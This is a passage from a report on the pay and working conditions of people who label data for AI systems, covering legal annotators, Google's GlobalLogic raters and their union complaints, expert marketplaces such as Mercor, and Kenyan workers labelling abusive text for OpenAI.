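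Hiring lawyers does not guarantee agreement either. In ACORD, two experienced lawyers and a student rated each clause from one to five stars for its usefulness to someone drafting a contract. They disagreed significantly on 21% of the ratings, and a panel of three to six lawyers settled the differences. Free Law Project (2025) added an "Ambiguous" label for citations on which its volunteer lawyers could not agree. By contrast, law students paid $7.50 an hour for *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) produced ratings with a correlation above 0.93. They worked on court judgments with a fairly fixed structure, so the difference probably comes more from the task than from the annotators.

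Some expert tasks have no single correct answer. *PLawBench* (2026) hired 39 people who had passed China's legal qualification exam, including practising lawyers and doctoral students, to write difficult legal questions and model answers. The team focused on whether the reasoning was sound instead of having several people label the same item. Each item took about three hours and cost over 100 yuan in labour. If the cost was close to 100 yuan, these experts earned about 33 yuan an hour, or less than $5, far below the wages of ACORD's American students.

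Other legal projects pay more for checking work than for producing it. *DLawBench* (2026) paid the equivalent of $25 to $40 an hour for annotation and $40 to $60 for validation by legal experts, and selected people partly by their work on a pilot task. For *LexPilot* (2026), undergraduates earned $7 an hour for drafting requests for legal advice, and two reviewers with master's degrees in law earned $15. Half of the undergraduates were law students, but they earned the same as the others for this task, which members of the public do without legal training.

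## Google's AI raters at GlobalLogic: different pay for similar work

Law students and other undergraduates earned the same for the same drafting task for *LexPilot*, but the people who rate Google's AI products have often earned different wages for similar work, depending on their degrees and employers. Google hires these raters through suppliers. One of them, GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, had about 1,800 raters in January 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025).

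### Generalists and super raters

GlobalLogic had long employed "generalist raters" to judge Google's search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. In 2023, it began hiring "super raters" for Gemini, Google's chatbot, and later for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) reports that super raters needed a master's degree or doctorate, but Fraizer writes that they usually had one. Many were teachers or writers, and small teams had specialist knowledge.

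Raters described the work to Varsha Bansal for a Guardian article, reproduced in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). A typical task showed a question and two AI answers. The rater chose the answer that better followed the guidelines and checked whether its claims were true and its sources accurate. Super raters also rewrote answers and made up prompts. Rachael Sawyer, a generalist, at first reviewed Gemini's summaries of meeting notes and chats, but later worked only on violent and sexual material. Such material is sensitive because it can harm the people who read it. Some prompts came from real users, so they may also have contained private details.

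The work of generalists and super raters came to overlap. Outlook Business reports that generalists took on increasingly complex tasks, and Fraizer writes that super raters earned more for the same kind of work. A data worker with a doctorate gives a similar account in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. The worker's employer, which the report does not name, had recruited biology experts but gave them different work from everyone else for only one task.

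### What each tier earned

Press reports give several figures for GlobalLogic's pay. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) repeats WIRED's figures for direct employees and for people hired through other contractors. The raters' survey in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* gives averages as well as ranges.

| Source | Generalists, per hour | Super raters, per hour |
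|---|---|---|
| Bansal, starting pay | $16 | $21 |
| Fraizer, starting pay | $16 | $20 or more |
| Alphabet Workers Union, survey | $16.00 to $19.57, average $17.47 | $20 to $30, average $21.85 |
| WIRED, direct employees | — | $28 to $32 |
| WIRED, hired through contractors | — | $18 to $22 |

Differences in date can explain most of the discrepancies between the figures for super raters. The Alphabet Workers Union says some of those hired in 2023 started at $28 to $32, which matches WIRED's range for direct employees. The starting wage of $21 that workers gave Bansal in 2025 probably applied to people who joined later. By the time of the survey, few super raters can have been earning the higher rate. If everybody had earned either $20 or $30, an average of $21.85 would mean that fewer than one in five earned $30. That fits a direct employee's estimate, given to WIRED, that nearly 80% of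 her colleagues were still on contract.

WIRED's pay range for super raters still extends $2 beyond the survey's at each end. The union does not state how many people answered, so the survey may have missed the lowest and highest earners.

Experience made little difference to pay at RaterLabs, another company whose raters worked on Google's search engine. From January 2023, its raters earned $14 or $14.50 an hour depending on years of experience, up from as little as $10, according to CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*. Experience therefore raised pay by at most 3.6%.

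### The pay survey and the dismissals

On 21 January 2025, members of the Alphabet Workers Union used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send all the raters a survey about pay and conditions. One of them was Ricardo Levario, a former school worker who had been among the first 25 super raters. About two weeks later, according to Fraizer, GlobalLogic banned raters from using those channels during working hours. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that a manager in a recorded meeting encouraged raters to share jokes and memes, but called talk of money, days off and benefits "more of a one-on-one thing". US law protects employees' right to discuss their pay. An employer that lets them chat about other non-work subjects must also let them discuss their working conditions.

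Levario complained to Hitachi the day after the meeting. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job. He told Eidelson that managers had accused him of breaking the new policy. Another super rater, Michael Bailey, recorded a disciplinary meeting in which a team leader objected to his efforts to "rally the troops". Bailey shared the recording in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and learned about the recording, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey too.

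In April, raters published a letter asking for standard pay bands, paid leave for temporary and subcontracted workers, and a route to permanent jobs. They argued that better conditions would reduce the cost of replacing people, which they estimated at $540,000 in a month, assuming that 50 people left and that replacing each cost 30% of a $36,000 salary. Giving 1,800 full-time raters another $1.68 an hour, the average raise in the survey, would cost about $524,000 a month. Savings from lower turnover would cover this only if the raise prevented nearly all of those 50 departures.

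GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of 2025. In July, it ordered those in Austin, Texas, to return to the office, which some could not do because of disability, caring responsibilities or the cost of travel. In August, more than 200 people who rated Google's AI lost their jobs without warning, in at least two rounds. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, told WIRED that the only reason he was given was a "ramp-down on the project".

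Workers allege that the August layoffs came amid attempts to suppress their protests. The evidence of retaliation is stronger in Levario's case, because he lost his job within days of complaining and the manager's comments about pay are on record. Layoffs had been under way for months before August, and GlobalLogic may have had another reason to cut jobs, since internal documents seen by WIRED suggest that it was using raters to train an AI system that could replace them.

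GlobalLogic declined to comment to Bansal or Fraizer. Google says that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employ the raters and are responsible for their working conditions. Google also says it audits suppliers against a code of conduct.

### The complaints and the 2026 ruling

The union filed three complaints with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise. The first, from 18 February 2025, alleges coercive rules and retaliation (NLRB, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers*, 2025). The second, from 7 March, alleges retaliation and surveillance and also names the staffing firm Digitive (NLRB, *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer*, 2025). The third, from 30 May, concerns a dismissal and has the same title as the first (NLRB, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers*, 2025).

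The board's records last showed the three cases as open in December 2025, November 2025 and April 2026 respectively, with no published decision in any of them. The board could not decide cases for part of 2025 because it had too few members. In December 2025, an individual in Florida filed a further complaint about coercive rules and retaliation, which the NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) lists as open. The record does not show whether that person was a rater.

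Even if the raters win, the board will not equalise their pay, because the complaints are about how GlobalLogic treated people who discussed pay or organised. The board can order a company to change its policies or reinstate workers with back pay, but it cannot award punitive damages.

In April 2026, the National Labor Relations Board ruled in a separate case that Google was a joint employer of people who write and design for it through another supplier, Accenture, and had to bargain with their union (*Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers*, 2026). Google can now challenge that status in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (Smith, 2026) reports that Google said it did not object to the workers forming a union but was not their employer.

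The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters, and the union's three complaints do not name Google. But the ruling matters for equal pay because a union that can bargain with only one supplier can do little about pay differences between suppliers. If Google had to join the negotiations, the union could ask it to require all its suppliers to pay the same minimum rate.

### Equal pay for equal work

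GlobalLogic's pay differences could reflect raters' qualifications, the difficulty of their tasks or the firm that employed them. These reasons count differently under the standard of equal pay for equal work.

In the union's survey, super raters earned an average of $4.38 (25%) more an hour than generalists. As with the student assistants in the inflation project, the standard rules out this premium if both groups did the same tasks equally well. Neither the press nor the union reports accuracy by tier. But some GlobalLogic workers said they had to be 97% accurate, so the company apparently measured accuracy and could have based pay on it instead of on degrees.

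Paying more for harder tasks is consistent with the standard, since the work is no longer equal, but GlobalLogic often didn't do this. About 70% of the promoted workers in the survey received no raise, and some people turned down jobs as reviewers or team leaders because the added responsibility came with no extra pay.

Employers could also pay more for difficult tasks rather than for the people who do them. Suppose a biologist spends four hours of a 40-hour week on questions that only a biologist can judge. A premium of $4.38 an hour costs $17.52 a week if it covers only those four hours, and $175.20 if it covers all 40. An employer might reasonably pay it all week to keep the biologist available, but that does not make the biologist's ordinary ratings worth more than a generalist's.

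The pay difference between employers is the hardest to defend. At the midpoints of WIRED's ranges, a direct employee earned $30 an hour and a subcontracted super rater $20 for the same work, a difference of $20,000 over 2,000 hours. Fraizer also reports that subcontracted workers earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the staffing agencies had taken their share. Hiring dates may explain part of the gap, because GlobalLogic paid some of its earliest recruits unusually well. But a rater's start date does not change the work either, unless longer service has made the rater better at it.

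Pay also differed more by employer than by tier. A generalist on the average of $17.47 earned $2.53 less than a subcontracted super rater on $20 and $12.53 less than a direct super rater on $30. The employing firm or the date of hiring therefore accounted for about 80% of the gap between the generalist and the direct super rater. This calculation is rough because it combines two sources and because some generalists also worked for staffing firms.

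Paid leave widened the gap. Full-time employees received sick leave, holidays and annual leave, temporary direct employees received only sick leave, and contractors received none unless local law required it. Raters without holiday pay lost six days' wages in the six weeks around Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. A subcontracted rater on $20 an hour who worked eight hours on each of the other 24 weekdays earned $3,840, while a full-time employee on $30 an hour with paid holidays earned $7,200 for working the same days.

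GlobalLogic could argue that staffing agencies let it hire quickly when Google needed more raters and shrink when a project ended, but that doesn't explain why agency raters should earn less. Workers who can lose their jobs at short notice might expect higher pay. The agencies' fees may also take up much of what GlobalLogic saves through lower wages. If GlobalLogic paid direct employees $30 an hour and paid an agency the same rate, and the agency kept $10, the agency rater would earn a third less and GlobalLogic would save nothing on wages.

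In their letter, the raters note that several staffing firms paid much the same and suggest that the firms may have coordinated wages. Similar pay is weak evidence of coordination, because the firms were recruiting similar people for one client and could have arrived at similar rates independently.

### What raters said about the quality of their work

Raters' accounts of their work don't measure label quality. Bansal spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, several of them anonymously, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

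One rater said her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time, she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. If a task had two such answers and she read 250 words a minute, reading would take four minutes, so the new limit would cut the time left for checking and rating from 26 minutes to 11. Such a limit can make even annotators on hourly pay rush if they fear losing their jobs for working slowly.

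Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in autumn 2024, said managers first told her to put quality before speed. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in. A super rater said he had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics, although he knew nothing about either.

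Until December 2024, raters could skip questions outside their expertise. Google then told contractors to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. That may be enough for judging whether an answer is clear, but a rater without medical knowledge may reward a fluent medical answer that is wrong. The notes would help only if somebody used them to send the question to a specialist.

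Raters whose answers differed had to discuss them until they agreed. One worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Agreement reached under pressure is poor evidence of accuracy, and it could hide a specialist's correct objection. GlobalLogic could measure agreement more reliably by comparing raters' answers from before any discussion.

In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Lauzon said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something, instead of spending an hour on research. If that was common, some ratings of Google's AI repeated the AI's own mistakes, and better-qualified raters would have added little.

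Google told Bansal that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Bad ratings could still do indirect harm, by misleading Google about which answers are good or by being used to train an automated rater to the wrong standard.

### A survey of American data workers

Raters at GlobalLogic earned more than many other data workers in the United States. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 U.S. data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and they were paid for a median of 29 hours a week.

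The sample was not random. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, which may have attracted people who were unhappy with their jobs. The union also has an interest in publicising bad conditions. The results are therefore better evidence that these problems exist at several companies than of how common they are.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiplied the two medians to estimate annual earnings of $22,620. This assumes 52 weeks of paid work, and it leaves out other income, although 55% of respondents had at least one other job. Pay also differed by type of employment:

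| Type of employment | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

The contractors' median comes from only 21 people. Fifty-six percent of the contractors received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees, so the gap in effective hourly wages was probably wider than the 50 cents between the medians.

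Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours earned $435 a week, so three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce their effective hourly wage to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. More than half (53%) also took qualification tests without pay. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their effective hourly wage, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the legal minimum for some period.

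The survey partly supports the GlobalLogic raters' complaints about time and training. About 69% of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of them often found it too short for accurate work. The survey also found that 46% received tasks without adequate training at least several times a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% regularly had this problem, but that figure is less informative because it appears to include people who had it only about once a month.

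Only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Many dealt with violent or offensive material, but 62% had no mental health support from their employer. Many still wanted to keep their jobs because they could work from home at hours that suited them. This mattered especially to people who were ill, disabled or caring for relatives, who may have had few other ways to earn a living.

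## Marketplaces for specialists: the same work advertised at $24 and $300 an hour

The American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour, but companies that recruit lawyers, doctors and other professionals advertise pay many times as high. These companies include Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Scale AI's Outlier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes such firms as middlemen, because they find the professionals and supply their work to AI developers such as OpenAI and Meta.

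### How the marketplaces recruit, screen and charge

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies. It turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it to find professionals. Josh Dzieza reports this history in a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

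One of the workers, Katya (not her real name), had worked in marketing until AI took over much of the job. She answered an advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led to Mercor's website. An AI called Melvin interviewed her by webcam and asked specific questions about her CV. Some weeks later, Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed software that monitored her computer.

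Other firms rely more on tests. In December 2026, AfterQuery wanted capital-markets specialists with a degree and at least two years' experience, and allowed applicants one attempt at its assessment, according to AITraining.jobs' *Capital Markets Expert (ECM, DCM, Leveraged Finance)*. The same job board sells practice for such tests at $9 to $39. The experts who wrote tasks for *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional work, had at least three years' practical experience. They took an exam in their field and then did a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. Over half of the workers in the American survey had taken tests without pay.

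Mercor advises its clients to set hourly rates by field and experience. It agrees the rate with the client and adds a fixed percentage as its fee. With a 30% fee, for example, a client would pay $130 an hour for an expert who earns $100. Mercor also recommends hiring annotators as independent contractors, because project lengths are unpredictable. The contractors then bear most of the cost when a project ends early.

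### What the specialists write

A typical task starts with a question that a client or colleague might ask. The specialist writes a model answer and then a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking other answers. If the question is whether a tenant can end a lease early, a lawyer's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds the notice period in the lease | 5 |
| Cites only cases that exist | 4 |
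| Explains when the tenant still owes rent | 3 |
| Warns that local law may override the lease | 3 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the third scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. The developer can have another AI model mark thousands of answers this way and train the first model to score higher. Real rubrics are longer. For *ProfBench* (2025), 38 professionals from eight countries wrote 80 tasks, each with around 15 to 60 criteria, and rated each criterion's importance.

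Developers sometimes want only questions that their models get wrong, so a worker must first find a weakness, which can take hours. Other specialists write out the reasoning behind each step of a model answer. Mercor also hires teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants to act out the work of a real office and produce a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and presentations. A second team uses these files to set problems for an AI system. One worker told Dzieza they had spent 16 hours a day on such files for several days.

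Most of this material is invented, so it is not sensitive in either sense. But in her second project, Katya judged chatbots' conversations with real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Such conversations can contain private details.

Demand has moved towards specialists partly because ratings from ordinary annotators produced chatbots that sounded clever but were often unreliable. Models improved faster at programming, where a computer can check whether the code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write down what makes one good.

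A developer can also justify paying a high wage for a rubric because it can be reused. If a lawyer on $150 an hour spends four hours writing one, the rubric costs $600. Over 10,000 answers, that is six cents each, less than the crowd workers in the Maryland suicide-risk study cost for each person they assessed.

Meanwhile, companies have cut general work. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that in autumn 2025, Scale AI dismissed a team of generalist contractors, and xAI cut more than 500 data labellers to concentrate on better-paid specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, which supplied workers for several of the experiments on pay.

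### Advertised rates in late 2026

In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed-matter physics up to $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg figures cited by PYMNTS. These are the highest rates in particular adverts, and most specialists can expect less. Across all kinds of AI training work, the median advertised rate in early December was $50, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

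The figures of $24 and $300 come from a comparison in *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the same job board, AITraining.jobs. Its software reads the platforms' public job boards every hour. The edition of 4 December 2026 used adverts from the previous 28 days. For each kind of work, it found each platform's median hourly rate and divided the highest median by the lowest. The first row of the table covers only jobs open to US residents, while the others apparently include jobs in every country.

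| Kind of work | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) | 12.5 |
| Law, medicine and finance, all countries | $300 (Surge AI) | $12 (Welo Data) | 25 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
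| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

The widest gap is unusual. Across the ten kinds of work that AITraining.jobs compared for US residents, the typical ratio was 4.35.

"Law, medicine and finance" is a very broad category. AITraining.jobs even files *Geophysics Expert*, a job for a mineral-exploration geophysicist, under it. One platform might be hiring surgeons and the other bookkeepers, so the comparison does not show that two equally good lawyers would earn $24 and $300 for the same task. The gap is smaller within each field. In finance it is still tenfold, but "finance" can cover anything from merging companies to checking invoices.

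Comparing only jobs open to US residents does not remove the effect of location either, because Americans can also apply for jobs open worldwide, and the platform may have set those rates for applicants in much poorer countries.

AITraining.jobs has a commercial interest in attracting applicants. It earns a commission when some of them sign up through its links, gives more weight in its rankings to platforms that pay referral fees, and sells recruitment services to AI companies. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but striking pay gaps are good publicity for a site that offers to find people better pay. Its less striking figures are probably a better guide for most professionals. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $80 an hour and typical rates ran from $50 to $170.

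### Why an advertised rate is not income

Mercor's totals suggest that many of its contractors work few paid hours. In autumn 2025, the company said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had recently put the average rate at $95 an hour, so $50 would pay for just over half an hour's work.

By August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. That is about $133 each per day. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* puts the company's average pay for October at $110 an hour. At that rate, contractors would average about eight and a half paid hours a week, though the totals may include people between projects, and a minority work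 full time.

AfterQuery's capital-markets job paid $115 an hour for 5 to 40 hours a week. Someone who worked the maximum 40 hours in all 52 weeks would earn $239,200. Suppose instead that a specialist applies for ten such jobs and gets four, each providing 22 hours a week for six weeks. AfterQuery pays for approved work, so suppose also that reviewers reject 5% of it.

| Activity over the year | Hours | Pay |
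|---|---|---|
| Ten screening tests, three hours each | 30 | $0 |
| Reading instructions for four projects, eight hours each | 32 | $0 |
| Waiting for tasks, four hours a week for 24 weeks | 96 | $0 |
| Rejected work | 26 | $0 |
| Approved work | 502 | $57,730 |
| Total | 686 | $57,730 |

The effective hourly wage is $57,730 ÷ 686, or about $84. That is still excellent hourly pay, but the year's income is less than a quarter of what the advert appears to offer, and less than the $62,400 someone would earn in a full-time job at $30 an hour. A contractor in the United States would owe about $8,200 of it in self-employment tax, nearly twice what an employee on the same pay would contribute, and would have to arrange their own health insurance.

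Whether this is a good deal depends mostly on what the specialist does with the rest of their time. A salaried banker could do the work in the evenings and treat the money as a large bonus. An unemployed banker has 28 weeks without a project, and may not be able to fill them with other work if the next project could start at any moment.

Katya, who was saving for the deposit on a flat, enjoyed her first project, but it stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. On her next project, managers would announce tasks half an hour ahead, and hundreds of people would rush to finish them before they ran out. In an extract in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), one worker asks how long the evening's tasks will last, and another asks whether there will be time to sleep.

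Contractors can also lose pay because of events unrelated to their work. After hackers attacked Mercor in March 2026, Meta paused its projects with the company. Contractors on those projects could not log hours until work resumed, according to WIRED's *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026).

### What sets the rate

Professionals generally won't label data for much less than they can earn elsewhere. A radiologist has little reason to label scans for $24 an hour when a hospital pays far more. ProfBench reports that its hourly pay often exceeded that of full-time jobs in the same professions, to attract the best-qualified people. Contract workers may need such a premium just to make up for missing benefits and gaps between projects.

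That floor disappears when professionals lose their jobs. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, found in August 2025 that it had over 16% fewer job adverts than a year before and each attracted 26% more applications. Handshake also recruits for AI training, so it profits from both sides of this market. An unemployed lawyer may accept $40 an hour for work that a practising lawyer would refuse at $100, even if both would do it equally well.

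Scarcity explains why a civil rights lawyer can attract a higher offer than a software engineer, even though the engineer's salary may well be larger. Few lawyers know the field, and a developer that needs this knowledge for a deadline may care little about the price. Budgets also matter, since a client can easily pay $400 an hour for 20 rubrics but not for 5,000 people to watch videos.

Harder tasks often don't pay more, though they ought to. Katya's third project resembled her first, but she also had to find questions that the AI couldn't answer correctly. She had the same amount of time as before and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described projects on which demands rose while time limits and pay fell. One retail specialist's time limit per task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

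The platforms can impose such changes because their contractors have little power to resist. Contractors often do not know who the client is, so they cannot learn what it is paying or offer to work for it directly. Those who find out are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Mercor tells contractors that its support staff cannot reverse a decision to remove someone from a project. A contractor who complains about the rate risks losing the work, and the platform can find a replacement from a long list of applicants.

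### Mercor's Musen project

In November 2025, Mercor cancelled a large project for Meta and offered the contractors similar work at a lower rate. Forbes first reported this after speaking to five of them. The project, called Musen, involved reviewing video and audio from Reels, the short-video service on Facebook and Instagram. Contractors were locked out of the project's Slack channels, and several said the new offer came within hours.

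Business Insider found that more than 5,000 people worked on the Musen project at its peak. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, dates its cancellation to 11 November, and an email gave "project scope changes" as the reason. Several contractors said they had recently heard that Musen would last until the end of the year. The new project, Nova, paid $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who accepted the offer to join Nova said the tasks were identical, and that people had wanted to boycott it but could not afford to.

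A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. The spokesperson added that the company always makes clear that such work is temporary, but a company can do that and still lead people to expect another seven weeks of work. Meta declined to comment.

In its email about Nova, Mercor presented the lower rate as a trade for steadier work and a higher limit on hours. Someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen earned $420. They would have to work 26.25 hours on Nova, nearly a third more, to earn the same.

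Nobody outside the companies knows who kept the money saved by the pay cut. If 5,000 people worked 20 hours a week, cutting their pay by $5 an hour saved $500,000 a week. Under the pricing Mercor recommends, Meta would get all of that and also pay Mercor a smaller fee. With a 30% fee, Meta's price would fall from $27.30 an hour to $20.80, and Mercor's share from $6.30 to $4.80. If Meta had instead agreed to a fixed price of $27.30, Mercor's share would have risen to $11.30.

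Musen is also an example of how poorly an average rate predicts what a contractor will earn. Two months before the cancellation, Foody had said that Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale AI and Surge AI. It later emerged that at least 5,000 Mercor contractors were earning $21. The company advertises its specialists, but much of its work was evidently the same kind of general rating that GlobalLogic's staff did, for similar pay.

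### Do expensive specialists produce better data?

The companies say that more expensive annotators produce better data, and they advertise their annotators' credentials. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI promotes its Supreme Court litigators and musicians with gold records. Mercor argues that saving 10% on each item is not worth the risk of having to retrain a model on better data, and that experts are less likely to cheat to earn a little more. All three have a commercial interest in these claims, and none supports them by comparing expensive annotators with cheaper ones.

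ProfBench offers some independent evidence that credentials do not guarantee good work. Its rubric writers had doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience, and had worked for an average of more than five years since their last degree. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of their criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The researchers reasonably see this as a sign of their own high standards, but it also means that the well-paid experts' first drafts were not good enough to use unchecked. No lower-paid group wrote the same rubrics for comparison, and such a group might have done much worse.

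Comparisons between groups are easy to get wrong. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of how well AI judges translations, used 35 professional translators and 82 in-house assessors with good English. Both groups received the same training materials, but only the translators had to pass a test of correcting translations, so any advantage they had could come from that selection and not from their professional experience. The researchers also used two translators' judgements as the correct answers when scoring a third, so an error that the experts shared would count as correct, as in the Maryland study.

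Pressure can also cancel out the benefit of hiring an expert. The retail specialist whose time limit fell to three and a half hours turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for ideas about how to defeat an AI, although the client was paying for human expertise. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, had it rewrite the text.

Even without such problems, a specialist has to be much better to be worth 12.5 times the price, though not by as much once the cost of review is included. Suppose that a rubric takes three hours to write and that a reviewer paid $300 an hour needs one hour to check it. The total is $1,200 with a $300-an-hour writer and $372 with a $24-an-hour writer. If 90% of the expensive writer's rubrics pass the review, each usable one costs $1,333. The cheaper writer is better value only if more than about 28% of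 their rubrics pass. Without the cost of review, that threshold would be about 7%. A $300 specialist can therefore be good value for difficult legal work, where a beginner's attempts would mostly fail, but poor value for judging whether a chatbot is polite.

Researchers could test whether the extra cost is worthwhile by training one copy of a model on rubrics from expensive writers and another on rubrics from cheaper writers, then having lawyers compare the answers without knowing which model produced them. AI developers have the data and money to run this test, and may have done so privately.

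### Well-paid freedom or training a replacement?

These jobs can be very attractive to people with another income, who can choose their hours, work from home and earn more than most part-time jobs pay. The work can also be interesting. Katya said her first project felt like having a real job, and she liked finding out how the models behaved. Chris, a television writer, knows prize-winning producers and directors who support their families through this work, though they do not advertise it.

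The same flexibility can be miserable for somebody who depends on the money. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads calls the arrangement "the gig economy to the very extreme". Chris's monitoring software recorded his time to the second, and people who mentioned going over the limit tended to disappear from the project. He began to switch the software off while he read instructions, and to finish slow tasks unpaid. This made him appear faster than he was, so the time limits looked realistic to managers.

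Many also fear that they are helping to eliminate their own professions. Chris lost his regular work on a television show after the production company began drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor who rates clips for Mercor, joked to The Wall Street Journal, "I'm training AI to take my job someday."

Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, doubts that replacement will be so simple. The demand for experts suggests that professional work involves knowledge that models have not picked up from text. Mary L. Gray, who co-wrote *Ghost Work*, says that technology researchers have no training in the social side of how people work. This is a good reason to expect models to struggle with parts of many jobs. It is weaker reassurance about employment, because a company may need fewer lawyers once AI can do even half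 of their work, and the rubrics are meant to teach models what they lack.

A specialist who refuses to train AI would do little to protect the profession's income. Suppose that 1,000 members of a profession of 100,000 each earn $50,000 by training AI, and that the result lowers everyone's income by $1,000 a year. Together, the 1,000 gain $50 million once, while the profession loses $100 million a year. If each of them contributes equally to that loss, one person who refuses gives up $50,000 to save each member of the profession about $1 a year, and the platform will probably find a replacement anyway.

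Although the profession would lose, clients would gain from cheaper legal or financial advice. But most of the people harmed by the change would not have chosen it, and specialists paid by the hour get no share of later earnings from their rubrics. A professional association could try to negotiate a share for all its members. It would first have to find out which AI developers were buying the work, which Mercor's contractors are not allowed to reveal.

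## Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text: low pay, harm and support

In late 2021, OpenAI began buying labels for descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse, which could harm the people who read them. The annotators, in Nairobi, took home $2 an hour or less. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on anonymous interviews with four people who had worked on the project. Zach Robertson, a doctoral student at Stanford, earned $100 an hour writing difficult questions to test ChatGPT for the same client, according to Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024).

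### The work and the pay

GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had learned from text across the internet and often produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted to build a filter by training a second AI system on labelled examples of abuse. The filter could check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and remove abusive text from the training data of later models. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with offices in Kenya. About three dozen annotators worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

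Some passages were hard to classify. One annotator asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if a rape victim later appeared to take part willingly, and the documents record no reply.

Most of the annotators were "agents", the junior grade. Quality analysts checked the agents' work.

| Part of pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent's basic salary | 21,000 shillings ($170) a month |
| Bonus for explicit content | About $70 a month |
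| Agent's take-home pay, with that bonus | At least $1.32 an hour |
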